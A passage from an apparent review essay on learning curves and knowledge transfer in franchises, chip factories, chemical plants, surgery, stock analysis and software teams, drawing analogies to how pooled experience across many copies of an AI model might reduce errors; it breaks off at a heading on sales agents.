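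Franchises provide further evidence for copying first and adapting later. *When innovation hurts* (BYU News) describes Jensen's study of master licensees, the companies that build a chain's stores overseas. Those that followed an additional 10% of the chain's plan, or 33 more steps, gained 20 more stores over eight years. After that the advantage faded, and catering to local markets became more important. *Reproducing knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) likewise links inaccurate copying to the failure of franchise units. Licensees with plenty of money might find it easier to both follow the plan and open stores, so the plan itself may account for only part of the extra growth.

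### Clients who do not share

An AI provider can face boundaries like those between the ten franchisees even if it runs every copy of a model in the same data centers. A bank may let its own copies share notes but forbid the provider from using its sessions for anyone else, though the terms vary between providers and products. Some clients also compete with one another, and a lesson about pricing loans may be valuable to a bank mainly because other banks have not learned it.

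Suppose a provider runs a million copies for a thousand clients of equal size, all doing similar work, with an exponent of 0.3. If all the clients share with each other, the error rate is 1.6% of a lone copy's, as calculated earlier. If each client's thousand copies share only among themselves, the error rate is 12.6% of a lone copy's. If half of the clients allow full sharing, their common pool has 500,000 copies and an error rate about 2% of a lone copy's. On these assumptions, a provider can get most of the benefit of pooling as long as a fair number of clients agree to share.

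This works less well if the unwilling clients do a different kind of work. Hospitals and law firms, for example, have strong reasons to keep their records private. If 10,000 copies work in hospitals and only 100 of them are allowed to share what they learn, the pool's error rate on hospital work is about four times what it would be if all 10,000 shared. Lessons from a million copies in other businesses might not make up the difference.

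The franchisees in Pennsylvania apparently learned little from one another, but an AI client that keeps its sessions private can still use a model that the provider has improved with other clients' sessions. Each client therefore has an incentive to refuse and let others contribute, especially if its competitors use the same model. The provider could offer a discount for permission to use a client's sessions, or try to extract general lessons and leave out the confidential details. Someone would then have to separate the two, and a client's most useful lesson may also be the one it most wants to keep private.

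## Chip factories and chemical plants: deliberate engineering and exact copying

A pizza chain can spread only lessons that someone has noticed. Chip and chemical companies pay engineers to look for lessons by running experiments, tracing failures to their causes and testing fixes. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) credits Levy with distinguishing this induced learning from autonomous learning, which comes from practice alone. Induced learning also includes planning before production starts. In *Adaptation in the Production Process* (1965), Levy proposed a learning function in which the rate of learning could depend on things a firm controls. Training and earlier experience helped explain why some workers learned faster than others.

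Learning rates vary so much that repetition alone is unlikely to explain them. In 1984 Dutton and Thomas collected rates from more than a hundred studies, ranging from a 45% fall in costs with each doubling of output to an 8% rise. Over the first hundred units, the fastest rate would cut the cost per unit by 98%, while the slowest would raise it by two-thirds. Differences between products must explain some of this, but rates vary even within a single plant. Lapré and Van Wassenhove report in *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories* (2001) that Dutton and Thomas concluded that a firm's learning rate depends on what the firm does, so managers should not treat it as a constant.

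Wright's formula cannot separate the two kinds of learning, because output is its only measure of experience. A simple extension adds deliberate effort:

cost = a × Q^(−b) × E^(−c)

Q is cumulative output, E is cumulative engineering work, and c measures how strongly cost responds to that work. If engineering grows in proportion to output, a plot of cost against output alone will have an exponent of b + c. If b is 0.1 and c is 0.2, for example, the plotted exponent is 0.3, which means cost falls by 19% each time cumulative output doubles. But if cumulative output doubles and the firm does no additional engineering, cost falls by only 7%.

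Deliberate effort can also lower productivity. In *Behind the Learning Curve*, Adler and Clark (1991) tracked cumulative hours of training and engineering-change work in two manufacturing departments at an electronic equipment company. In one department, engineering changes raised productivity and training lowered it, while in the other the effects were reversed. Lapré explains that engineering changes tended to help when they were meant to make the product easier to build, and could disrupt production when they were meant to make it perform better. Some of the harm may also have been temporary, since a change that interrupts work at first can save labor later. With only two departments, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

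### Engineers and yields in chip factories

A chip factory makes many chips at once on a disk of silicon called a wafer, and its yield is the share of chips that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as many as 90% of chips may be faulty early in a product's life, and fewer than 10% later on. If processing a wafer always costs the same, each working chip costs nine times as much at a 10% yield as at a 90% yield. Small errors matter because they accumulate over many steps. If a process has 300 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged, the yield is 74%, but if each leaves 99.8% undamaged, the yield falls to 55%.

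Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved with cumulative engineering but not with cumulative volume in the early stages of a manufacturing process. In mature processes, both contributed. One likely reason volume did not help early on is that engineers cannot tell from a faulty chip which step damaged it, so they can make many faulty chips without learning how to prevent them.

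Introducing a new process also disrupted learning on the existing ones, because engineers left their usual work to debug it. The car plant's third model may have raised defects in the first model for the same reason, as Levitt and colleagues suspected.

These results are less certain because firms do not assign engineers at random. If firms send engineers where a fix looks easiest, the results will overstate what more engineering would achieve elsewhere. Volume also helps indirectly, by giving engineers failures to study. Lapré cites a 1997 study in which Li and Rajagopalan found that the cumulative number of defective units explained improvement better than the number of good ones.

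### Research that follows expected sales

Engineers at one chemical company may have learned little even from failures. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American firm. They also had detailed records of the firm's research and talked to its staff. Cost and experience were most strongly linked for chemicals on which the firm had carried out specific cost-cutting projects, especially research on the production process. But production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed that research.

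Sinclair and colleagues explain the link by expected sales. A chemical that has sold well will probably keep selling, which makes research on it more worthwhile. Suppose a research project costs $200,000 and saves 50 cents a kilogram, so that it pays for itself after 400,000 kilograms. A chemical that sells a million kilograms a year would reach that point in about five months, while one that sells 20,000 would take twenty years. The company will therefore research the first chemical and not the second. A plot of cost against cumulative output will then show a learning curve, even if the chemists never looked at a production record.

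Unlike learning by doing, this account predicts that a company expecting huge sales of a chemical it had never made could do the research first and start production at a low cost. It also predicts that production of a chemical with a long history would stop improving once the company planned to discontinue it, however much more of it the company made before then.

The finding comes from one company and may not apply where production supplies the ideas, as at the car plant, where managers picked fixes from the workers' whiteboards. But an AI developer could easily produce the same pattern. If the developer earns most of its revenue from programming, it may buy more programming exercises and hire more programmers to check the model's answers, whether or not it learns anything from users' sessions.

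### Quality projects in a tire-cord factory

Engineers can work hard on quality without speeding up improvement. A second paper titled *Behind the Learning Curve* (2000), by Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove, covers a decade of quality projects at a factory that made tire cord, the material that reinforces tires. The researchers classified 62 projects by the knowledge they produced. Know-why is an understanding of what causes a problem, and know-how is confirmation that a particular action gives the desired result. They related the number of completed projects of each type to the share of output the factory scrapped.

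| Type of project | Know-why | Know-how | Effect on waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighting | Low | Low | No clear effect |
| Artisan skills | Low | High | No clear effect |
| Unvalidated theories | High | Low | Slowed the reduction |
| Operationally validated theories | High | High | Sped up the reduction |

Only a quarter of the projects, about fifteen, produced both kinds of knowledge. The unvalidated theories often came from experts in the firm's central research department, who had not developed their ideas far enough for a full-scale factory.

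Lapré and colleagues argue that having both kinds of knowledge also makes a lesson easier to spread. This is plausible, since Szulanski found that uncertainty about why a practice works is one of the main barriers to transferring it. Someone who knows why a lower temperature reduces breakage can work out whether the same change will help on a different machine. But the waste measurements come from one factory, so they are only indirect evidence about other sites.

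The firm had less success when it tried to spread its method of producing such knowledge. It had run scientific experiments on one production line, using it as a laboratory, and achieved huge productivity gains. It then set up three similar lines in other plants, where the gains fell short of expectations. Lapré and Van Wassenhove suggest that the new lines lacked both managers' support and people with varied enough knowledge to solve problems that crossed departments.

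Many problems never become the subject of a project. Lapré describes a 2002 study in which Tucker and colleagues observed hospital nurses dealing with 120 problems. In 92% of cases, the nurses ignored possible underlying causes. They were busy, felt competent when they coped on their own, and may have hesitated to take up a doctor's time. An AI agent can likewise work around a broken tool to finish a task. The user gets a result, but the next copy of the agent will run into the same problem unless someone looks through the records and repairs the tool.

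### Intel's Copy Exactly! method

Once engineers have a process that works, a company with several factories has to reproduce it at each one. The chipmaker Intel does this with a method it calls Copy Exactly!, which is probably the closest human precedent for duplicating a trained AI model.

Intel used to let each factory make its own improvements when it adopted a new process. Chipmakers named each generation of technology after the approximate size of a chip's smallest features in microns (thousandths of a millimeter). In the 1-micron generation, two factories that were already making other chips changed much of the equipment and many of the settings. They then needed several months of extra work to catch up with the first factory to use the process, which kept improving in the meantime. In effect, each factory repeated the same learning curve. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor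 manufacturing output*, blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output. In the 0.8-micron generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

Associated Press' *When Intel says 'Copy Exactly,' it means it* (2006) dates the strategy to the mid-1980s, but Intel developed the full method for its 0.5-micron generation in the early 1990s. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. The length of a single cooling hose had once caused a catastrophic problem. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship program, an Intel leader recalled that even the paint and the tiles were the same. When the 21 people at a meeting asked to vote on the idea, the speaker agreed but claimed 22 votes, enough to overrule all of them.

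Intel allowed exceptions where exact copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. European factories, for example, had to cope with a different electricity supply. Otherwise, engineers compared each new production line with the original at four levels:

1. The inputs to each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures
2. The result of each step, such as the thickness of a film
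3. Test structures that combine several steps
4. The finished chips

If the lines differed at any level, engineers had to find the cause. They could not adjust another setting to make the results match, because that might disrupt something nobody was measuring.

The main reason for this strictness was incomplete knowledge. At a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery explained that Intel copied whole systems because it did not completely understand the process. Copying therefore lets a company transfer a process that works without knowing why it works. Similarly, a developer can copy an AI model's skill at tax returns without knowing which weights produce it, because a complete copy includes all of them.

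The policy annoyed many engineers, who had been trained to make improvements and rewarded for them. They could still propose changes, but all sites had to adopt an approved change together, usually within a week. Each site therefore received the others' improvements and could not drift from the common process.

In the 0.5-micron generation, two new factories matched the yields of the original development line from the start, and all three lines then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, this had become routine. Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle defect appeared in the chips' metal lines, engineers needed to check only the few known exceptions and possible copying errors. They narrowed the search to two possible causes and within a week found a typing mistake in the settings. Testing every combination of old and new settings takes four tests for two changes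 and 1,024 for ten.

These results come from Intel's own engineers, and the generations differed in more than the method of transfer. Hatch and Mowery provide more independent support. They found that some knowledge gained while developing a process is specific to the development site, and that companies introduced new processes more successfully when they duplicated that site's equipment in the factory. Having a dedicated development facility and locating it near the factory also helped. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001) likewise conclude in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* that success depends on reproducing complex routines within the firm.

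Exact copying reduces variety. If the development line uses a poor setting, every factory will use it too, and none will find a better one by doing things differently. In the terms used earlier for a million AI copies, making factories identical raises the transfer term θ, because a fix at one site will work at the others. But it also raises the correlation ρ, because the sites have similar experiences. Ten factories provide as much independent experience as about five if ρ = 0.1, and as much as about two if ρ = 0.5.

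Intel reduced this loss by not requiring exact copying while it was still developing a process. Later it could also test a new approach at one site before introducing it everywhere. It is hard to tell how much Intel still lost, because it had no comparable group of factories that could choose their own methods. Mowery noted that companies specializing in making other firms' chip designs updated their processes more often and in smaller steps. An AI developer could preserve some variety more easily, by giving a few thousand copies of a model different instructions and adopting the instructions that worked best.

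### How much chip firms learn from one another

Copy Exactly! spreads improvements within one company. Irwin and Klenow estimated how much learning passes between companies, using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 makers of memory chips called DRAMs. The formula for experience, like the one for the pizza stores, has two transfer terms, θ_home for other firms in the same country and θ_abroad for foreign firms.

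The researchers had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, a firm with a larger share of the market charges a larger markup:

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 is their assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. A firm with 18% of the market would therefore have a cost equal to 90% of the price. "Cost" here means the cost of making one more chip, minus the value of what the firm expects to learn from making it.

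The learning rate averaged 20%, meaning that costs fell by 20% each time experience doubled. On average, a chip made by another firm was estimated to add 0.28 times as much experience as a firm's own chip if the other firm was in the same country (θ_home), and 0.32 times as much if it was abroad (θ_abroad). A firm therefore learned about three times as much from its own chip as from another firm's, and national borders made no clear difference. For a firm with a tenth of world output, the other nine-tenths would add almost three times as much experience as its own production. At a learning rate of 20%, this would make its costs about 34% lower than if it had learned only from its own production. Complete sharing would lower them by another 27%.

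Chip firms apparently learned much more from their rivals than working shipyards or competing pizza franchisees did. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to friends at other companies, but firms in joint ventures did not seem to learn more from their partners than from other firms. They also lacked data on research spending after production began, so some of what they measured as learning could have come from the kind of planned research that Sinclair and colleagues found.

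Knowledge carried over less well from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found marginally significant effects in only two of seven generations. But *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found widespread carryover between generations of another type of memory chip, so weak carryover is not true of all chips.

Similar spillovers between AI developers would shrink the leader's advantage from pooling. Suppose one developer has 80% of all experience and its only rival has 20%, with a learning exponent of 0.3. Without spillovers, the leader makes 34% fewer errors than the rival. If each developer learns 30% as much from a unit of the other's experience as from a unit of its own, the gap falls to 18%.

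### Pooled AI learning and the capacity to analyze failures

If AI systems improve mainly through induced learning, more copies produce more failures to learn from, but the rate of improvement depends on how many failures someone can diagnose and how many fixes they can test. The earlier formula can illustrate the difference if Q is the number of sessions and E is the amount of analysis. Suppose again that b is 0.1 and c is 0.2, and that a million copies share their experience.

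| Growth in sessions | Growth in analysis | Error rate (lone copy = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 times | None | 25% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 6.3% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1.6% |

The exponents are guesses, but the earlier figure of 1.6% for full pooling holds only if analysis grows as fast as use. A developer with a fixed team of analysts would still gain something from more sessions, because it could see which failures were most common and work on those first. It may also be able to train a model on sessions without diagnosing each failure, if something in the session, such as the user's response, reliably indicates success.

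AI can supply part of the missing capacity. It can read thousands of session records, group similar failures and suggest causes. When the failure is in software, it can also write a fix and run the tests. A chip company needs years to train more engineers, but an AI developer can start more copies in minutes. If analysis grows as fast as use, the full exponent of 0.3 applies again.

The copies that analyze failures use computing power that could otherwise serve customers, so a developer must decide how to divide it, much as a chip company decides where to send its engineers. Adding copies also doesn't always make testing faster. A software fix may need only a few minutes of tests, but a new chemical process needs a trial in a real plant, and a change in how a model gives investment advice may take years to evaluate.

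AI analysts may also miss the same things as the copies whose work they review. If a model misunderstands a tax rule, another copy with the same weights may read the session and see nothing wrong. The developer could have a different model or a tax accountant check a sample of the sessions, but relying on human experts would again limit how many it could review.

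## Heart surgeons and stock analysts: whether experts keep their performance when they move

Intel moved a manufacturing process to a new factory by copying everything around it, down to the bends in the pipes. But when an expert changes workplace, only the person moves. If the expert then does worse, part of what looked like personal skill must have depended on the old surroundings. Likewise, when a developer starts a copy of an AI model at a new employer, the copy has all the same weights but not the old employer's staff and systems.

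### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. Their data, described in an earlier version titled *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covered every coronary bypass in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Most of the surgeons were contractors, while the nurses and technicians who assisted them typically worked for a single hospital.

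The measure of performance was the share of patients who died in the hospital. Some surgeons take sicker patients, so a state agency estimated each patient's risk of death from such factors as age, kidney failure and heart failure. A surgeon's adjusted rate is then

adjusted death rate = (observed death rate / expected death rate) × statewide death rate

If 4% of a surgeon's patients die when the agency expected 5%, and the statewide rate is 3%, the adjusted rate is 2.4%.

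One surgeon, whom Huckman and Pisano picked as a stark example, had an adjusted rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 3.6% at another. The second hospital might simply have been worse. To separate the hospital's quality from the surgeon's familiarity with it, they fitted a formula to individual patients:

log odds of death = patient's risk factors + β_here × N_here + β_elsewhere × N_elsewhere + earlier results of the surgeon and the hospital

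The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the patient's chance of dying. N_here is the number of bypasses the surgeon performed at the same hospital in the previous quarter, and N_elsewhere is the number at other hospitals. The estimated coefficients were β_here = −0.0106 and β_elsewhere = −0.0003. Ten more operations at the same hospital were therefore associated with 10% lower odds of death, and ten more elsewhere with 0.3% lower odds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

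Comparing busy surgeons with less busy ones cannot separate the effect of practice from that of talent, because good surgeons attract more patients. But talented surgeons should do well wherever they operate, so if talent explained the results, a surgeon's caseload at other hospitals should predict patient survival about as well as their caseload at the same hospital. In Pennsylvania, caseload at other hospitals was a worse predictor. Studies of people who change jobs have another problem, which is that people have more experience by the time they reach the second employer. Observing surgeons at two hospitals in the same quarter avoids this.

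Huckman and Pisano measured experience by the previous quarter's operations, which makes it less likely that good results attracted the patients. But a surgeon who has always done better at one hospital for some other reason may send more patients there, so practice at that hospital may not explain the better results. The estimate for experience at other hospitals is also imprecise. Huckman and Pisano could reject that this experience counts in full (θ = 1), but an effect half as large as the local one is only about one standard error from their estimate.

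The loss was also modest, and a surgeon at a less familiar hospital was far from a beginner. Huckman and Pisano calculated that a typical surgeon with a 60/40 split between two hospitals could lower an adjusted death rate of 3% to about 2.7% by moving all operations to the main one. If every surgeon in the state had done the same, about 12 fewer patients would have died each year, out of roughly 600.

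### Star analysts who changed employer

Stock analysts at investment banks study companies in one industry and advise investors on which shares to buy. Their work seems easy to move between banks. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) reports that most analysts who change banks stay in New York, follow the same industry and serve the same investors. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street for the paper, 85% believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

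They tested this belief on 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks between 1988 and 1996. A star was anyone on the annual list in *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that asks money managers to score analysts and names the top four in each industry. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list in 1996. In the year after changing banks, 46% of the stars did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

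*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) broke the result down by type of move. The shares of moves in the table come from the 2004 article, which compared the six largest banks with the other 72.

| Move | Share of moves | Performance afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To a bank with weaker support | About 25% | The largest fall, along with solo moves |
| To a similar bank | 57% | A fall that lasted two years |
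| To a bank with better support | 18% | No significant fall |
| With teammates, to any bank | Not given | No significant fall |

One can make sense of most of this pattern by dividing performance into three parts, as Huckman and Pisano did for surgeons:

performance = person + firm + match

"Person" is what the expert can do anywhere, "firm" is what the employer provides to anyone in the job, and "match" is what the expert gains from knowing that particular employer. An analyst who moves between similar banks loses only the match, and can rebuild it in a couple of years. An analyst who leaves a large bank for a small one also loses the large bank's data, assistants and sales force, and does not regain them with time. One former Merrill Lynch analyst spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have obtained in under an hour.

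By this reasoning, analysts who moved to better banks should eventually have done better than before, once they had learned how their new banks worked. Groysberg and colleagues found no such improvement. The ranking may partly explain this, since an analyst who is already ranked first cannot rise.

### Luck, promotions and demotions

Stars might also decline because nobody stays lucky. If an analyst's score reflects both lasting skill and luck, the people at the top of the list in any year have probably had better luck than usual, and their next scores will tend to be closer to the average:

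expected next score = average + r × (this year's score − average)

Here r is the share of the differences between analysts that comes from lasting skill. If r is 0.8, an analyst who scores 50 points above average this year can expect to score 40 above average next year, even without changing firms.

Luck does not fully explain the rankings. *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (2014) considered whether stars were merely lucky when investors first elected them. According to the abstract, which the investment blogger Eddy Elfenbein (2011) quoted, top-ranked analysts went on to make better "buy" recommendations, even after the researchers allowed for other visible differences between analysts. The rankings could still overstate the stars' skill, however.

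Stars who stay put also tend to fall back toward the average, so they are the right comparison. Groysberg and colleagues report that, from the third year on, analysts who moved between similar banks did as well as those who had not moved. That recovery is hard to explain by luck alone, because if movers had just been luckier than stayers before they left, they should have fallen behind and remained there. However, about 36% of the hired stars left their new bank within three years, and if the least successful left first, the remaining analysts would appear to have recovered.

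Selection is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Hwang, Liberti and Sturgess (2013), in *On the Performance of Financial Analysts*, point out that most job changes amount to promotions or demotions. A small bank may be able to hire a star from a large one because the star's performance is already declining, while large banks pick analysts who are improving. The two groups would then perform differently even if neither employer had any effect. Selection could also explain why analysts who moved with colleagues did better, since colleagues are more likely to follow an analyst whose prospects look good.

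Hwang and colleagues therefore studied 87 mergers between brokerage firms, which gave analysts new colleagues and resources without their choosing to move. The accuracy of their earnings forecasts barely changed relative to that of other analysts covering the same companies. Hwang and colleagues also studied 3,201 mergers between companies that analysts follow. Analysts who had personally covered both companies coped better with the merged one. Having a colleague who had covered the other company did not help on average, but it did help when the two analysts worked in the same place. Hwang and colleagues conclude that most of an analyst's performance is personal and portable.

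This is strong evidence about forecasts, but it does not contradict the study of stars as directly as it seems to. The mergers mostly added resources, and stars who moved to better-equipped banks did not improve either. An analyst whose bank merges may also keep familiar colleagues and systems, whereas one who leaves alone loses them. Money managers also score analysts on more than their forecasts, including how easy they are to reach, how good their written reports are and how well they pick shares, and the magazine gives larger investment firms' votes more weight. A bank's sales force can affect much of that without making forecasts more accurate.

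Accuracy figures may not show some of the difficulty of starting a new job. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after changing employer, keeping their forecasts close to everyone else's, with no significant effect on accuracy overall. A newcomer who stays near the consensus can be about as accurate as before while giving investors less new information.

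Analysts probably keep their forecasting skill when they move, and their rankings probably fall because of some mixture of lost support, lost familiarity and selection. The 20% average overstates the effect of moving itself.

### What the experts left behind

Huckman and Pisano could not tell whether the benefit of local experience came from knowing the hospital's staff, equipment or routines. They did test whether influence could explain it, since a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best anesthesiologists and nurses. When they added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses to the formula as a stand-in for influence, the benefit of local experience shrank by about a fifth but remained statistically significant. The difference between the benefits of local and outside experience was no longer statistically significant, so influence could account for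 part of the result.

Later research isolates the role of colleagues better. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used American Medicare records to count how often the doctor who performed a heart procedure had worked with the physicians who cared for the patient before and after it. Chance largely determines which doctors treat an emergency patient together, because hospitals set work schedules weeks ahead and nobody knows who will have a heart attack. Chen compared patients of the same surgeon or cardiologist. One standard deviation more shared experience, roughly the difference between a typical team and a fairly familiar one, lowered deaths within 30 days by 14% for bypasses and by 10% for a less invasive procedure that widens the artery with a balloon.

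Familiar teams achieved this with less treatment, so doing more for each patient does not explain the result. In Chen's account, a surgeon learns how to interpret a particular physician's messages, or silence, and the physician learns how that surgeon operates and adjusts the aftercare. General experience was a poor substitute for this familiarity. For the balloon procedure, the benefit of familiarity would disappear only if a doctor's own experience were about four standard deviations above average, and hardly anyone has that much.

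Deaths among inventors provide a test in which nobody chose to leave. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of Americans who died early. Eight years later, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was down by 15%. The survivors still had their own skills, and the researchers ruled out disruption at the firm as the main reason for the losses, which came from close-knit teams.

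Familiarity also affects how fast a group learns something new. *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning* (Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2001) used data on 660 patients at 16 hospitals that were adopting a less invasive form of heart surgery. All the teams had excellent reputations and took the same three-day course. The new method gave nurses and other assistants larger roles. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) drew on 165 interviews at the hospitals and found that the method disrupted the precise routines of conventional surgery, so teams had to relearn how to work together.

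*Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a summary of the results by the journal's publisher, reports that operations generally became quicker with experience, but at very different rates. One community hospital was slower than average for its first seven cases. By its fiftieth case, its estimated time for a comparable operation was 132 minutes, compared with 220 for the average hospital. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, a hospital would need more than five times as much experience to close a gap of that size.

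The surgeon at the fast hospital chose people who already worked well together and kept the trained team unchanged for the first 15 operations. One of the slowest learners was a famous academic hospital that picked its team mostly by who was available. Only three of its four trained core members attended the first operation, and its surgeon said, "I try to do something new on every case." The differences in learning rates are well established, but the reasons for them are less certain. The best and worst of the 16 hospitals differ in many other ways, and the fastest of any 16 estimated curves is probably partly due to luck. The study also measured speed, not survival.

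The evidence that experts depend on familiar colleagues is much stronger than the evidence that they depend on familiar equipment or written routines. *Human Capital and Organizational Performance* (Bartel, Phibbs and colleagues, 2011) found that patients did worse when hospitals used nurses who had less experience there than the regular staff, but those nurses were less familiar with their colleagues as well as the wards.

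### What a copied AI model would lose

A copied model keeps all of the "person" part of its performance. The other two parts depend on the employer, much as they do for people. A copy that starts at a firm with poor data and slow systems will probably do worse than one at a well-run firm. The loss from moving should be small for self-contained work, such as forecasting earnings from public reports, and larger where the copy has to know whom to ask or which unwritten rules matter. Detailed notes about the old employer's staff will be of little use, and old notes could even do harm if the copy follows the previous employer's procedures at the new one.

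Other problems that arise when people change jobs should not arise when an AI system is copied. Groysberg and colleagues describe coworkers who resented a star's pay and withheld information, and stars whose past success made them slow to change. A copy draws no salary, though employees who fear for their jobs may be just as unhelpful to it. The old employer also loses nothing, because it can keep the original, whereas the co-inventors lost their partner permanently.

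The largest difference is that an employer's AI copies need to learn its systems only once between them. If learning a bank's procedures takes 40 hours, a thousand new employees will spend 40,000 hours on it. The first AI copy could record what it learned for the other 999. Human coworkers can't share what they learn about working with the model so easily, so each has to find out when to trust it and how to phrase a request. Once they have, that knowledge should apply to every copy of the same model, including those at their next employer. But it may go out of date when the developer updates the model, so people who work with a system that improves every week could have to keep relearning how to use it.

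Local knowledge also limits what an employer gains from copies elsewhere. Suppose a million copies work for various employers, the learning exponent is 0.3, and a third of a lone copy's errors come from not knowing its employer. All million copies can pool what they learn about the job in general, but only copies at the same employer can pool local knowledge. At an employer with a thousand copies, the error rate falls to about 5% of a lone copy's, compared with the 1.6% calculated earlier for full pooling. At a small business with a single copy, it falls only to about 34%, and any further improvement has to come from that copy's own experience there.

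## Software teams and call centers: learning curves in knowledge work

Companies already use AI models for a good deal of programming and customer support, so the learning curves of people in those jobs may be a closer guide than those of shipyards or surgeons. They are also harder to measure, because the hours spent depend as much on the task as on the person. Liberty ships were nearly identical, but one programmer may fix a typo while another spends a week on a fault that appears only when two systems run together.

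To measure learning in knowledge work, researchers choose something that recurs often enough to average. In software, they measure the time per change request, the time to fix a bug or the number of defects in a finished project. In call centers, they measure issues resolved per hour or revenue per call. All of these measures can mislead. A support agent can close more chats by hurrying customers who then come back the next day, and an engineer who gives up on hard bugs will look fast if the average includes only solved ones.

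Varied tasks also make the estimates noisier. Suppose researchers compare the average logarithm of task time for two groups of n tasks each, before and after experience has doubled. The standard error of the difference is

standard error = σ × √(2/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time. A learning exponent of 0.3 cuts time by 19% with each doubling of experience. On an assembly line where times vary by about 10% (σ = 0.1), a fall of that size reaches two standard errors with two tasks in each group. If σ is 1, so that a fairly long task takes 2.7 times as long as a typical one, each group needs about 185 tasks.

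If managers give the hardest tasks to the most experienced people, measured learning curves understate how much people learn, and collecting data on more tasks does not fix this. If difficulty rises in proportion to (experience)^h and the true learning exponent is b, the measured exponent is b − h. With b = 0.3 and h = 0.2, a programmer who learns as fast as the car plant did would appear to improve by only 7% per doubling of experience. The bias is smaller in call centers that send each call to whoever is free.

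### Which experience helps programmers

In *Learning from Experience in Software Development*, Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007) studied productivity using more than 14 years of records on a telecommunications company's major product, from the start of its development. For change requests that one developer completed, experience with the same system raised productivity the most. For work that groups and whole units completed, varied experience with related systems played a larger role. Experience with unrelated systems had the least effect at every level.

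The difference probably arises because larger changes affect several systems at once, so a group needs people who know how those systems fit together. The weak effect of unrelated experience resembles the lack of transfer between dissimilar products at the high-technology hardware factory. The ranking of the three kinds of experience is probably more reliable than a single learning rate would be, because programming tools also changed over the 14 years.

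Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, asked how far an individual engineer should specialize. They measured how long engineers took to fix bugs at an Indian software company with more than 10,000 engineers. Engineers with more experience were faster, even at tasks that were new to them. Working on a wider variety of modules (parts of a program) slowed engineers down at first but made them more productive later. An early version of the study appears in Narayanan's dissertation, *Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects* (2007).

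To measure specialization, the dissertation adapts an index that economists use for market concentration:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_m²

Each s is the share of an engineer's past work that went into one module, and the score is the sum of the squared shares. An engineer who split the work equally among four modules scores 0.25. One who spent 70% of it on one module and 10% on each of the other three scores 0.52, although both worked on the same four modules. Variety was important only for engineers whose experience was highly concentrated, so the best preparation seems to have been specializing in one module and having some experience with others.

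A new team member also slowed colleagues down, especially in small teams, and possibly more than a departure did. Narayanan found this surprising. One possible explanation is that someone has to teach the newcomer, while departures are less disruptive because software companies often have a replacement "shadow" an engineer who is about to leave.

Huckman, who had also studied the Pennsylvania surgeons, worked with Staats and Upton to study how much familiar colleagues help programmers. Their paper, *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), used records from Wipro, a software services company based in Bangalore. The data covered 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees, according to Huckman and Staats (2013) in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*. For each team, the researchers counted how often its members had worked together in the previous three years and adjusted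 for team size. Teams with 50% more familiarity produced 19% fewer defects and deviated 30% less from their budgets.

If defects follow a power law in familiarity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.52, or 30% fewer defects when familiarity doubles. That is steeper than the car plant's curve, but familiarity is a different measure from cumulative output. A team that has hardly worked together can double its familiarity with one more project. Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or project managers. More years in a particular role were also associated with better results, but more years at the company were not consistently associated with them.

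Some of this effect may come from managers keeping successful teams together, or giving familiar teams follow-up work for a client they already know. In *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, Staats found that familiarity gained in the same location helped significantly more than familiarity gained while working from different places. This suggests that some of what colleagues learn about one another is hard to learn through messages and calls, although teams in one place may also have had simpler projects.

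### Sales agents who had to ask for advice

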